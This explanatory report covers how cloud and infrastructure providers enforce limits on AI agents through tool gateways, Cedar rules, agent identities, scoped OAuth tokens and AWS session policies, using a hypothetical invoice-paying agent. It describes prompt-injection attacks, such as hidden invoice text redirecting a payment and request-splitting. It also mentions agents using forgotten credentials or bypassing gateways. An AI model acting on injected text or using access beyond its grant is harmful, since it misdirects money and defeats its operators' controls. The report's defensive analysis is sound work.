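# Cloud and infrastructure providers as enforcement points for AI agent behavior

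## Where cloud providers stand between an AI agent and its actions

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions using software tools, with little step-by-step human direction. An agent books a flight or pays a bill by sending requests to other software, and many of those requests pass through the systems of cloud and infrastructure companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft and Cloudflare. A company in that position can identify the agent, refuse or slow its requests, or cut it off altogether, regardless of how a developer trained the model.

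Ordinary software also acts on the world, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online login, says the difference is that an agent's model selects actions as it runs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts as the agent both the model and the supporting software that gives it memory and connects it to tools. A language model needs that software to act because on its own it only produces text.

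An agent's basic unit of action is the tool call, a request to other software to read or change something. Even a read can expose private data or bring hostile text into the agent. Most tools rely on an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. Many developers now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for connecting AI models to tools and data, so that they don't have to connect every agent to every API by hand. An MCP server offers the tools, and the agent's software calls them. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The first version of the protocol had no way to check who was calling, as South notes; its developers added one later.

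### One payment, from invoice to bank

In this hypothetical example, built from ordinary components, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to read and pay supplier invoices. The wholesaler runs the agent on AWS and uses a model through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models. The agent's tool calls go through another AWS product, a gateway server that checks, limits and logs them. An outside payments firm supplies the payment tool. The bank's API sits behind Cloudflare, whose network receives traffic for other companies' sites and passes it on.

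An invoice for $4,200 arrives, and the payment goes like this:

1. The agent's program fetches the invoice with a tool call to the mailbox. It sends the text to the model through Bedrock, along with the wholesaler's instructions and a list of the tools on offer.
2. The model returns a short piece of structured text with the name of the payment tool, an account number, an amount and a reference. No money has moved. The program still has to send the call.
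3. The program sends it to the gateway. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, a page of guidance for customers, describes a check on each side. On the way in, the gateway verifies a token, which shows which application is calling, and tests the call against the wholesaler's rules. On the way out, it uses a different credential to reach the tool.
4. The payments firm's MCP server receives the call and makes its own request to the bank, with its own credential. MCP does not fully standardize this step, according to South, and firms often build it themselves.
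5. Cloudflare's network receives the request and forwards it to the bank's API. The bank checks the credential and the balance, then pays.

At the last step, the bank receives an amount, a destination and a valid credential, but not the invoice, the wholesaler's instructions or the text that led the model to propose the payment.

The gateway in step 3 is an enforcement point, the component that intercepts a request and lets it through or stops it. A separate component, the decision point, can decide which. In AWS's system, the gateway intercepts the call and a rules engine named Policy evaluates it. According to AWS's March 2026 notice *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, this separation lets a security team change what an agent may do without editing the agent's code. The wholesaler can therefore keep the finance department's payment limit out of the program that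 its developers rewrite every week.

### Four positions a platform operator can hold

A platform operator is a company that runs infrastructure an agent depends on. In the wholesaler's payment, AWS holds three positions and Cloudflare holds a fourth, but four separate companies could hold them instead. Each position gives the operator a different view of the agent and a different way to stop it.

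The host operates the machines that run the agent's program. It can restrict which files the program opens and which network addresses it contacts, and it can switch the machine off. But it cannot tell what an action means, so a correct supplier payment and a fraudulent one look to it like the same few kilobytes of outgoing traffic. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) may block a command to erase a disk but cannot determine whether a given email or file transfer falls within the user's task.

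A seller of model access has the fullest view of the reasons behind an action, because the invoice, the instructions and the proposed payment all pass through its service. It can filter them or refuse to run the model. It can also limit spending. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) describes a dollar limit that AWS began to offer selected customers in December. Once a user, group or role reaches the limit, Bedrock Gateway stops requests before they get to a model. This gateway sits in front of models, unlike the one in the wholesaler's payment, which sits in front of tools. But a seller of model access does not control what the agent's program does with the model's output, and there is no seller when a company runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

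The operator of a tool gateway can be much more selective. It has the name of the tool, the account number and the amount, so it can refuse one payment and allow the next. Until recently, a gateway had to decrypt each MCP request and search its body for the tool's name, and Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, reports that infrastructure teams usually turned down security colleagues who asked for rules on particular tools. Since the protocol's July 2026 revision, the name travels in a header at the front of the request, where commodity network equipment can read it. Under the new version, a server that reads the body must reject a request whose header does not match it. Older versions have no such check, so an agent's software could put a harmless tool name in the header and a different one in the body. Körbächer therefore tells operators to check the protocol version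 first. A larger gap is that a gateway governs only the calls routed through it.

The company that handles incoming traffic for the receiving service is at the far end. In the example, Cloudflare can block or slow any caller that tries to reach the bank, including agents that run on another cloud or use a model from an unknown source. It doesn't need the agreement of the agents' owners. But it sees nothing before the request arrives, so it cannot tell what the wholesaler asked for, and it has no influence over what the agent does elsewhere.

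Surapani and colleagues identify six places where they think a check could go, and find the same trade-off across them: the closer a check is to the resource rather than the model, the more power it has to enforce a decision, but the less context it has. Three of the six are in the agent's own software or right beside it, so whoever builds the agent largely controls them. They recommend using several layers together, which makes sense for the payment because the company best placed to notice an odd invoice can't hold back the money.

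### Why a prompt is not an enforcement point

The wholesaler could write "pay only approved suppliers" in the agent's instructions. It could also set a rule at the gateway that checks the account number in each payment against a list. The model processes the instruction together with all the other text it is given, and its output usually complies. The gateway, by contrast, runs the same check on every call it receives, regardless of what text produced the call.

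The difference is clearest under prompt injection, where text placed in material an agent reads leads it to follow someone else's instructions. Suppose an invoice contains a line, in white type on a white background, asking for the month's outstanding balance to go to a new account. Surapani and colleagues describe a very similar case in which a user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices, one message contains a hidden payment request, and the agent hands the job to a second agent without passing on the read-only restriction. Every login check succeeds, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. If the wholesaler's gateway checks account numbers against the list, it blocks the payment to the new account even though the injection worked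 on the model.

Model-level safeguards work through the model's own behavior. For instance, developers train models to refuse harmful tasks or to rank an operator's instructions above text found in a document. Surapani and colleagues accept that such training lowers the rate of unauthorized calls and want it as a first filter, but they object to relying on it alone. A failure rate of a few percent may be tolerable in a writing assistant, but an attacker who wants a bank transfer can keep trying until one attempt works, and a model's refusal leaves no record of which rule applied. AWS also tells customers that authorization through prompts alone is insufficient. AWS has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the alternative, but the academic review, which excluded vendors' marketing from its sources, came to the same view.

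Small error rates also cause trouble without any attacker. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a calculation by AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, that an agent that errs on 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 of them. The calculation, 0.999 to the power of 1,000, gives nearly 37%. It assumes that errors are independent and that a single one spoils the whole run, so it understates the chances of an agent that catches and repairs its own mistakes. It is about right for a payment run, because nobody can quietly repair a transfer to the wrong company.

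A fixed check can still apply the wrong rules. AWS calls rules "deterministic" if they give the same answer every time, and KBY Technologies observes that the word describes how the rules operate and doesn't guarantee that they are the right ones. If a fraudster's account number gets onto the wholesaler's approved list, the gateway will allow every payment to that account.

### Three functions for controls outside the agent

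Chan and colleagues define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate and influence what agents do to their surroundings. They compare training a model to giving a driver lessons, and agent infrastructure to the traffic lights and speed cameras on the road. Their definition excludes basic supports such as cloud computing itself, so a rented server is not agent infrastructure, but a control that a cloud company builds into it can be.

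One function of this infrastructure is attribution, which connects actions and other information to a particular agent, its user or another responsible party. The token in the wholesaler's payment provides some attribution, but it doesn't reach the bank, so the bank cannot tell which employee or agent began the transfer.

The second function is shaping interactions. An agent channel gives agent traffic a separate entrance, which a service could close during an emergency without locking out its human customers. An oversight layer combines a monitor with a way to intervene, such as holding a payment until a manager approves it. Rules on each call, spending caps and content checks also serve this function.

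Response, the last of the three, means detecting and correcting harmful actions through incident reports and rollbacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the same scheme and judges infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behavior to be less mature than the other two kinds. Payments give one reason to expect slow progress. The wholesaler can reverse an entry in its own ledger in seconds, but it may never recover money that has left the bank.

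### Reach, portability, incentives and regulation

How much these controls achieve depends first on what share of an agent's consequential actions passes through a point where someone can stop them. Controls on APIs don't stop an agent that clicks through a bank's website in a browser, as a person would. South warns that such agents bypass API-based authorization altogether.

An oversight layer helps the first company that installs it, as Chan and colleagues point out, but an agent ID is of little use until other parties recognize it. If each cloud provider creates its own form of identity and its own language for rules, the wholesaler's limits on payments may not carry over if it switches providers, or even apply to a second agent that it runs on another cloud.

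Providers also need a reason to enforce anything, and one reason is commercial. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, describes companies that have a person approve an agent's important decisions and so lose much of the time they hoped to save. AWS's answer, a service called Greenlight, released in preview on December 1, 2026, turns a customer's own rules into checks on the customer's agents. This gives AWS a motive to stop actions its customers do not want, but a much weaker one to stop actions that a customer wants and that hurt somebody else. Governments could require providers to stop those actions too. A regulator might find it easier to supervise a few large cloud companies than every business that builds an agent, provided that those companies can detect the harm and that the agents causing it cannot move elsewhere.

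## Agent identity and scoped tokens

The wholesaler's gateway can hold the accounts agent to a payment limit only if it can tell whether a caller is an agent, which agent it is, and for whom it acts. Many companies make this impossible. *Back to the Future*, a post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how people commonly give an agent their own password, so the service records a human user. Developers in a hurry often use an API key instead, a fixed string that works for anyone who presents it. If the accounts agent's key ends up in a log file, anyone who can read the log can call the payment tool.

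### How an operator learns which agent is calling

Long before AI agents existed, programs called other programs with nobody present to type a password, so cloud engineers gave running programs their own identities, called workload identities. NIST names one scheme for these, SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), as a starting point for agents. When an agent starts, a trusted service on the same machine looks up facts about the new process, such as the account it runs under and the software image it came from. If the facts match an entry that an administrator has registered, the service issues a certificate with the agent's name in it. The certificate typically expires within hours, and the service renews it. The agent proves its name by signing with a private key that it never sends to the other side.

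Google Cloud's Agent Identity builds on SPIFFE. Each agent that a customer deploys on Google's agent platform gets its own name and certificate. By default, Google ties the agent's access tokens to that certificate, so a thief who finds a token in a log can't use it from another machine. In Microsoft's Entra, the directory where many companies keep their employees' accounts, an administrator creates a blueprint for a type of agent and then creates individual agent identities from it. These identities have no password or key of their own. The software that runs them uses the blueprint's credential to get their tokens, so an administrator can stop every agent made from the blueprint by disabling it, but a stolen blueprint credential exposes all of them.

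These schemes work well where one company or one cloud controls both ends. A website that gets a request from a stranger's agent has no directory to consult. Until recently, it had to rely on the caller's network address and an easily faked line of text identifying the software. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that Cloudflare helped to develop, replaces that line with a signature. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own domain. The agent then signs parts of each request, including the site's name and an expiry time, and the receiving network fetches the key and checks the signature.

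A valid signature shows which operator's key signed the request, but not which customer asked for the action or whether the action is a good one. Signing is also voluntary, so an unsigned request could come from a person, an old program or an agent whose operator chooses not to identify it. In the wholesaler's payment, the signature wouldn't reach the bank, because the payments firm's server makes the final request. Cloudflare would learn only that the request came from the payments firm, which the bank already knew.

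### Copies of the same agent

Unlike an employee, a program can run as any number of copies at once. Suppose the wholesaler starts 50 copies of the accounts agent to clear a month-end backlog. All 50 match the same registered entry, so SPIFFE would normally give them the same name. If one copy reads a poisoned invoice and starts to misbehave, the payments firm can block that name, but this also stops the other 49.

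The opposite problem is worse for anyone trying to keep a harmful agent out, because somebody can run the same model, code and instructions under a new account and receive a fresh identity with no history. The identity belongs to the deployment, while the behavior comes from files that anyone with access can copy. Keeping the private key in a security chip stops a copy from using the old identity, but not from getting a new one. An operator could instead base the identity on a fingerprint of the code and model, but it would then change with every update, and two agents with identical fingerprints can still act differently because they have read different text.

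Early in 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper on agent identity. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE, 2026) asks whether the data that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for a task, and whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organizational boundaries. NIST then began a series of posts that drew on the public's replies. The first covered bad habits. Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed on October 27 and sets out principles for the systems that manage these identities. The project, now called *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence"), is still soliciting comments. Meanwhile, Google and Microsoft have begun selling their own systems for agent identity.

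*The Agent Access Model*, a design paper by Silverlock on Cloudflare's blog, takes a more radical approach by defining an "agent" as a single run of a single task. Tomorrow's run of the same program is a different agent with a different credential. This makes it easy to block one of the 50 copies. But an identity that lasts ten minutes can't build up a reputation, so any longer record has to attach to the operator or to the kind of task.

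### An OAuth token from consent to revocation

An identity shows who is calling. What the caller may do usually depends on a second credential, an access token issued under OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person give a program limited use of an account without giving it the password. A scoped token permits only named actions on named resources. Suppose the wholesaler's finance manager connects the accounts agent to the payments firm:

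1. The agent's program sends the manager's browser to the payments firm's login page. The manager logs in there, reads what the agent is asking for and consents. The program receives a one-time code and trades it for a token.
2. The token has a scope, which lists the permitted actions. It might contain "create payments" and "read payments" but not "add account holders." Ordinary scopes are short labels with no room for "up to $5,000, to this supplier." NIST points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests that lets a program ask for permission in that kind of detail.
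3. The token also has an audience, the service that should accept it. The bank should refuse a token meant for the payments firm, although this works only if the bank checks.
4. The token expires, perhaps after ten minutes. The program may also hold a refresh token, with which it can get new access tokens for weeks without asking the manager again.
5. For a smaller job, such as looking up whether a payment arrived, the program can exchange its token for a narrower one. It presents the token to a token service and asks for fewer actions or a different audience. Silverlock notes that the server's own policy determines what comes back, so the exchange standard, RFC 8693, makes narrowing possible without guaranteeing it.
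6. When the manager changes jobs, someone revokes the agent's access.

The first step, user approval, is weaker than it looks. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see repeated requests start clicking "allow" just to keep the work moving. A token issued after a careless approval is technically as valid as any other. Attackers already exploit the same habit by flooding a victim's phone with login prompts until the victim approves one.

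Access tokens can also be stolen. Most are bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use. A newer standard, DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), ties the token to a private key and requires the program to sign a new proof for each request. According to Silverlock, the proof covers the request's method and address but not its body. In a payment, the body typically contains the amount and account number. The proof therefore shows that a program with the right key called the payment tool, but not that the amount is the one a checker approved. Silverlock proposes that the component that checks a call freeze the complete request, including its arguments, and then send exactly that version.

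Revocation fails most often because an agent can act before it takes effect. Many APIs check a token's signature and expiry date without contacting the service that issued it, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports a formal proof by Parakhin that the number of unauthorized actions in this window grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. If the accounts agent can send one payment a second on a ten-minute token, it could send up to 600 after the manager withdraws permission. Parakhin's alternative limits how many times a program can use a token before it must check that the permission still stands. With a limit of 20 uses, at most 20 payments get through, however fast the agent works. In Parakhin's own comparison, this approach reduced unauthorized operations 120-fold. It also sends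 more traffic to the issuer and stops the agent when the issuer is down, but these drawbacks seem acceptable for payments.

On September 15, 2026, NIST finalized guidance on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026). It wrote the guidance with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), building on a draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*. The final version recommends how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). For programs, including AI agents, it recommends shorter token lifetimes, narrower permissions and tokens that work only with particular endpoints, according to a Chinese-language summary by sheryl (2026), *NIST IR 8587 權杖與身分聲明防護指引*. It also advises organizations to keep tokens out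 of logs and build files.

Revoking a token, even instantly, disables only that token. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) describes a token as portable authority accepted by a chain of systems that often have different owners. An attacker may therefore still have access through one system after defenders have closed the account, changed the signing key or revoked the token in another. In the wholesaler's case, the payments firm uses its own credential at the bank, so revoking the agent's token affects neither that credential nor a transfer the firm has already queued.

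### Acting as the manager or under its own name

The payments firm's records depend on what the token exchange puts in the new token. Under impersonation, the token names only the finance manager, so the firm can't tell the agent's payments from those the manager makes by hand. Under delegation, the token names the manager as its subject and the agent in an added "act" field. An agent can also get a token in its own name that names no user, which suits a payment run that starts at 2 a.m.

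Impersonation is popular because it needs no changes to existing systems and the manager's own limits apply automatically. But when a payment goes wrong, the manager can truthfully deny having sent it. NIST objects that impersonation destroys non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who carried out a transaction, which matters most for money and health records. It wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it. It has the same concern about agents that run on an employee's laptop under the employee's account, where they can open everything the employee can.

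An agent with its own permissions can expose data to users who aren't allowed to see it. If it serves the whole finance department, it needs access to whatever anyone there might ask about, so a clerk who can't open the payroll files could ask the agent what they contain. Letting the agent do only what both it and the current user may do solves this for one user at a time, but shared channels are harder. Silverlock gives the example of a channel where Alice may see revenue data and Bob may not. The agent summarizes a thread using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks a question about it. Limiting the agent to what both Alice and Bob may see protects the data but makes the agent less useful to Alice. Reusing an answer from her session would leak the data to Bob.

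Silverlock says that nobody can yet build a complete solution to this, and cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office work in which privacy-violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. A company that has to choose now would do better to run a separate session for each person and accept that information can't be shared between sessions.

### Session policies on AWS

For resources inside its own cloud, AWS offers a precise way to narrow what an agent can do. A program on AWS gets its permissions by taking on a role, a named set of permissions. When the agent asks AWS's token service for temporary credentials, it can attach a session policy, and the credentials then allow only what the role and the session policy both allow. AWS stresses that a session policy can only take permissions away. A security team can also attach a permission boundary to the role, which sets a maximum. An explicit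 denial in any policy that applies overrides every permission. If *R*, *S* and *B* are the sets of actions that the role, the session policy and the boundary allow, and *D* is the set that some policy denies, the agent is left with

(*R* ∩ *S* ∩ *B*) − *D*

If there is no boundary, *B* does not apply. A resource can have its own policy that grants access directly, under separate rules.

Suppose the wholesaler's developers have reused a role with broad permissions from an old finance application. For the step where the agent reads invoices, they attach AWS's ready-made read-only policy as the session policy. The security team's boundary limits the role to the finance files and the supplier list, and a separate company rule denies agents access to the payroll folder.

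| Action the agent attempts | Role | Session policy | Boundary | Explicit denial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Allows | Allows | Allows | None | Goes through |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Allows | Doesn't allow | Allows | None | Refused |
| Read customer records | Allows | Allows | Doesn't allow | None | Refused |
| Read the payroll folder | Allows | Allows | Allows | Denies | Refused |

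The second row matters most for preventing fraud. Hidden instructions in an invoice might cause the model to try to change a supplier's account number on the supplier list. These credentials block that change, which would otherwise defeat a gateway rule that checks payments against the list.

Unlike the boundary, the session policy applies only if the agent's own program requests it. An attacker who can run code inside that program can assume the same role again and leave the session policy out. The boundary is attached to the role itself, so it applies either way. AWS calls the session policy part of its strongest model because developers can fit one to each tool, which is true as long as the program isn't compromised. The credentials can also outlast the job. AWS's sample code requests a one-hour session, and the shortest session its token service will issue this way is 15 minutes, which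 is long enough for an agent to read many files.

Companies that use ready-made coding assistants can't add session policies because they don't control the code. They have to choose a narrow role in advance, but AWS reports that developers often pick their own administrator role. AWS advises customers to route agents' calls through MCP servers, partly because its own servers mark the calls that come from agents, but an agent with a command line can skip the servers and call AWS directly. The role and boundary still apply to those direct calls. They don't apply to the payment itself, which happens at the payments firm, where only the OAuth token applies.

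### When the original user drops out of the record

Suppose the accounts agent asks a second agent to check a supplier's tax number, and the second agent calls an outside registry and writes the result to the supplier list. If each agent logs in with its own credential, the entry in the supplier list's log names only the second agent. The finance manager who started the work appears in an earlier log on another system. An investigator has to match the two logs by timestamp, and the supplier list can't apply the manager's own limits because the request doesn't identify the manager.

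Token exchange can preserve the chain by nesting the previous agent inside the "act" field at each exchange, so that the last token names the manager, the tax agent and, inside that, the accounts agent. Under the standard, these earlier names are informational only, and services are to base access decisions on the user and the current agent. The nested names therefore help to assign responsibility afterwards but don't narrow the second agent's permissions. They are also lost as soon as one party in the chain logs in with its own credential instead, as the payments firm does at the bank.

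Tallam, who works at the software company Kamiwaza AI, uses the term "authorization propagation" for the wider problem of keeping limits on access intact while agents fetch data, hand over tasks and combine results. Tallam disagrees with the common industry view that prompt injection is the only new security problem with agents, and that the old tools will deal with the rest once that is solved. Even if no agent could be tricked, the system would still have to work out what authority the tax agent inherits, and whether a permission that was valid when the job began is still valid at the end.

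It would also have to decide who may see a combined result. One agent may be allowed to read which employees are on leave, and another to read sick pay by department. An agent that merges the two could reveal a particular person's illness even though both reads followed the rules. Attackers can do this on purpose. Tallam cites a study of an attack that splits a legitimate request into pieces that are harmless individually but together break the company's security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. A narrower token doesn't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to do each piece.

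Handing over authority is the part of the problem closest to being solved. Tallam describes a design by Prakash in which each agent adds a link to the token before passing it on, so the token carries its own history and each handover can only reduce its powers. Checking a token takes 0.049 milliseconds, and the system rejected all 600 attacks in its tests. In Surapani and colleagues' invoice case, such a token would carry a read-only restriction to the second agent, where the hidden payment request would fail. Tallam finds that the design does not address combined results, and that no published system yet covers the whole problem. Much of the trouble also occurs without an attacker, because people change teams and agents continue to rely on outdated records of who may see what.

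### A credential for a single task

Silverlock's design for Cloudflare combines several of these ideas. A company writes a template once for each kind of task. When a run starts, the system takes the template's permissions and removes any that either the person behind the run or the agent service lacks. The run can't exceed the remaining permissions, and its credential expires no later than the task ends. The model never receives the token's private key. The harness, which is the software that carries out the model's tool calls, holds the key and refuses anything outside the run's permissions, while separate network controls block connections to other destinations.

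The Trust Ratchet is unusual because it takes permissions away in the middle of a run. In Silverlock's example, an agent reconciles a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It may also open support cases with a vendor. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the model until the system has cut off access to the processor and the support desk and every control point has confirmed the change. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but the harness blocks the attempt because the agent no longer has permission. The agent can still post its summary, but only in a fixed format with no free text.

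A stolen token or a fooled model can do much less damage in this design than with a long-lived key. However, Silverlock presents it as a reference architecture and offers no measurements from a working deployment. Parts of it, including the ratchet, have no existing standard. If any control point fails to confirm a change, the response stays blocked, so one faulty component can halt the nightly run. Overly broad restrictions will also block harmless work. Silverlock concedes that data can still leak through an approved destination that an attacker has taken over, or by any route that bypasses the harness and the network controls. Cloudflare has a reason to favor the design because it sells the kind of network where such controls would run, but a company could adopt the short-lived credential and the ceiling on any cloud.

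### Valid tokens and bad payments

The controls described so far limit which actions are possible. Suppose the accounts agent's token lasts ten minutes, works only from the right machine, names the finance manager, and allows payments of up to $5,000 to approved suppliers. The agent can still pay the same invoice twice, or pay for goods that never arrived. At one payment a second, it could send $3 million before the token expired, and the payments firm would find nothing wrong with any of the 600 requests.

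AWS tells customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and to consider how much damage that would do. AWS says this could happen if the model misunderstands a request, reasons badly or follows planted instructions, or if a compromised tool misuses the agent's credentials. In each case the identity is correct and the token is valid. These examples cover only credentials that the owner meant to give the agent. NIST warns that agents looking for a way to finish a task may find and use forgotten credentials, in which case the scope of the assigned token no longer limits what the agent can do.

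A company could narrow the token further, to one payment of exactly $4,200 to one account. The agent could then do almost no harm with it, but whoever issues the token must first read the invoice, check the delivery and decide that the wholesaler owes the money, which was the job the wholesaler gave the agent.

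## Rules checked on each call

A company can check each call against written rules instead of limiting the agent's token to a single payment. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that an ordinary API gateway is too coarse for this. The gateway can allow or refuse access to a payments API, but the company wants to control which payments the agent makes, based on the amount and recipient in each request.

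AWS's product for checking those details is Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the rules engine behind the wholesaler's gateway. AWS previewed it in December 2025 and made it generally available in March 2026.

### One call through the gateway

Suppose the model has read the $4,200 invoice and proposed a payment. The agent's program sends the tool call to the gateway with an OAuth token. AWS validates the token before it evaluates any rule and rejects anonymous callers, according to AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

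According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway then builds an authorization request with four parts. The principal is the user or program that the token names. The action is the tool, and the resource is the gateway itself. The context holds the tool's inputs, in this case an account number, an amount and a reference. Other facts in the token, such as a username or role, become tags on the principal.

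The engine compares this request with its rules and returns ALLOW or DENY. The gateway forwards the call to the payments firm only if the decision is ALLOW. AWS logs the decision either way. An administrator can also set the engine to log decisions without enforcing them, so the wholesaler could run a month of invoices through new rules and see which payments the rules would have blocked.

Refusals in the log also show which rules are missing. Oswal and Cadeddu, who build a similar system at the company Aurite AI, record each kind of undefined action that an agent attempts, so that an operator can decide whether to allow it. They keep one row per kind of action because a refused agent could otherwise fill the table by retrying repeatedly.

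The gateway can also apply the rules before the agent calls a tool. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that when the agent's program requests the list of available tools, the gateway leaves out those that the rules would always deny. If no rule lets the accounts agent use the payroll tool, the model never receives that tool's name.

Some evidence suggests that showing the model fewer tools helps. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways. Some, including AgentCore's, list every tool for the model at the start, while others make it search for the ones it needs. With GPT-5.4, indirect attacks succeeded substantially less often through gateways that required a search, and almost all of the difference came from attacks injected through tools. AWS's filter is more limited, because a malicious tool stays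 on the list if a broad rule allows it.

### A Cedar rule for the accounts agent

Administrators can write these rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access decisions. (AWS has since added Dogwood, a compatible language that can also take earlier calls into account.) A Cedar rule either permits or forbids. It names the principals, actions and resources it covers, and it can add conditions. The wholesaler might write these two:

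```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___create_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"accounts-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "accounts-agent" &&
  context.input.amount <= 5000
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___create_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"accounts-gateway"
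)
unless {
  ["40117", "40233", "41890"].contains(context.input.account)
};
```

The permit rule lets the accounts agent pay up to $5,000. The forbid rule blocks anyone from paying an account outside the list. This example uses a shorter gateway address than a real one and assumes that the payment tool takes whole dollars.

The genuine invoice leads to a request to pay $4,200 to account 40117. The permit rule matches because the username and the amount both fit. The forbid rule doesn't match because the account is on its list, so the engine returns ALLOW.

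The invoice with hidden text leads to a request to pay $4,200 to account 99860. The permit rule matches again, but this time the forbid rule does too. In Cedar a forbid overrides every permit, so the engine returns DENY.

Cedar also denies anything that no rule permits. A payment of $6,000 to account 40117 would fail for that reason, although no rule forbids it. If *P* is the set of requests that match at least one permit rule, and *F* is the set that match at least one forbid rule, the gateway allows

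*P* − *F*

The order of the rules does not matter. In an emergency, the security team can stop all payments by adding one unconditional forbid rule, as AWS does in its sample code, instead of finding and editing every permit.

The permit rule checks the username, which comes from a signed token the model can't alter, and the amount, which the model supplies. A rule can keep the amount below $5,000 but can't confirm that it matches the invoice. Adding an input called "manager_approved" and permitting larger payments whenever it is true would be a serious mistake, because the model would fill in that field too.

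Rules also can't look anything up in the wholesaler's databases. AWS's *Schema constraints* limits them to the gateway's own vocabulary, mainly the caller's identity, the tool and its inputs. Someone therefore has to copy the approved accounts into the rule and keep them current. AWS caps each rule at 10 KB, according to its *Limitations*, which leaves room for several hundred account numbers. A wholesaler with more suppliers has to split the list across separate permit rules. Two forbid rules with half the list each would block every payment, because each account is missing from one of them.

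### What automated reasoning can prove

Automated reasoning can check these rules against every possible request, while tests cover only the requests someone thought to try. *Cedar* (2024) describes a rule language designed to be simple enough to translate exactly into logical formulas. A program called a solver then searches for a request that would break a stated property. It can prove that no such request exists or give the administrator a concrete counterexample.

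The wholesaler could use this to check that no payment ever goes to an unlisted account. Let *A* be the set of payment requests that all its rules together allow, and *L* the set of those that name a listed account. The solver checks whether

*A* ⊆ *L*

by looking for a request that is in *A* but not in *L*. The result would hold however many rules the wholesaler had, and whatever text the model had read.

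AWS runs more general checks when a customer writes rules or attaches them to a gateway. In one of its examples, a refund rule requires a customer to be in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once, so it can never permit anything. In another, a rule permitting small refunds has no effect because a broader rule forbids everything it permits. AWS's tools can also compare two versions of a rule set. In one case, an administrator adds a condition to the exception in a discount rule. This narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets a discount that the old rule refused, even though the edit looks stricter.

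These proofs are only useful if the engine follows the language's definition. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Headley and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team modeled Cedar in a proof assistant, proved properties of the model and tested the production code. The team found 4 bugs in the rule validator while writing the proofs, and testing exposed 21 more in various parts of the system. Cedar's users therefore have more reason than usual to trust that the engine applies a rule as written.

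But a solver can't check whether the rule is the one the company wanted. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* states a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less" and then offers a rule that permits amounts below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. A general check wouldn't catch this error because the rule contains no contradiction.

Rules that permit too much are more dangerous. A new engine denies everything, so an administrator may start with a baseline that permits every action and then forbid the exceptions. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors* uses this pattern and notes that, with the baseline alone, every authenticated user can call any tool. The baseline is convenient, but it also permits new tools by default. If the payments firm adds a tool for creating new payees, the accounts agent can use it until somebody writes a rule against it.

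### Turning plain language into policy

Many people who set a company's payment rules can't write Cedar, so AWS lets them describe a rule in English and has a language model draft the code. Software checks that the draft refers to real tools and inputs, then looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions. It sends any errors back to the model for another attempt. A person still has to review the result and create the policy from it.

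In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) measured how often such drafts are wrong. They gave GPT-6-Luna 200 written requirements for which they already had correct Cedar policies. When the model wrote the policies directly, 132 (66%) allowed exactly the right requests. Their system first breaks the requirements into small statements for a reviewer to approve, then checks each draft against those statements. With the same model, it got 178 right (89%).

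Worryingly, 19 of the 197 policies that the system completed were wrong, although all 197 had passed its own checks. The approved statements for those 19 had misstated the requirement, and in 17 cases they required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denies. The reviewer in such a system can be a person or another model, and the study didn't measure how well human reviewers would do.

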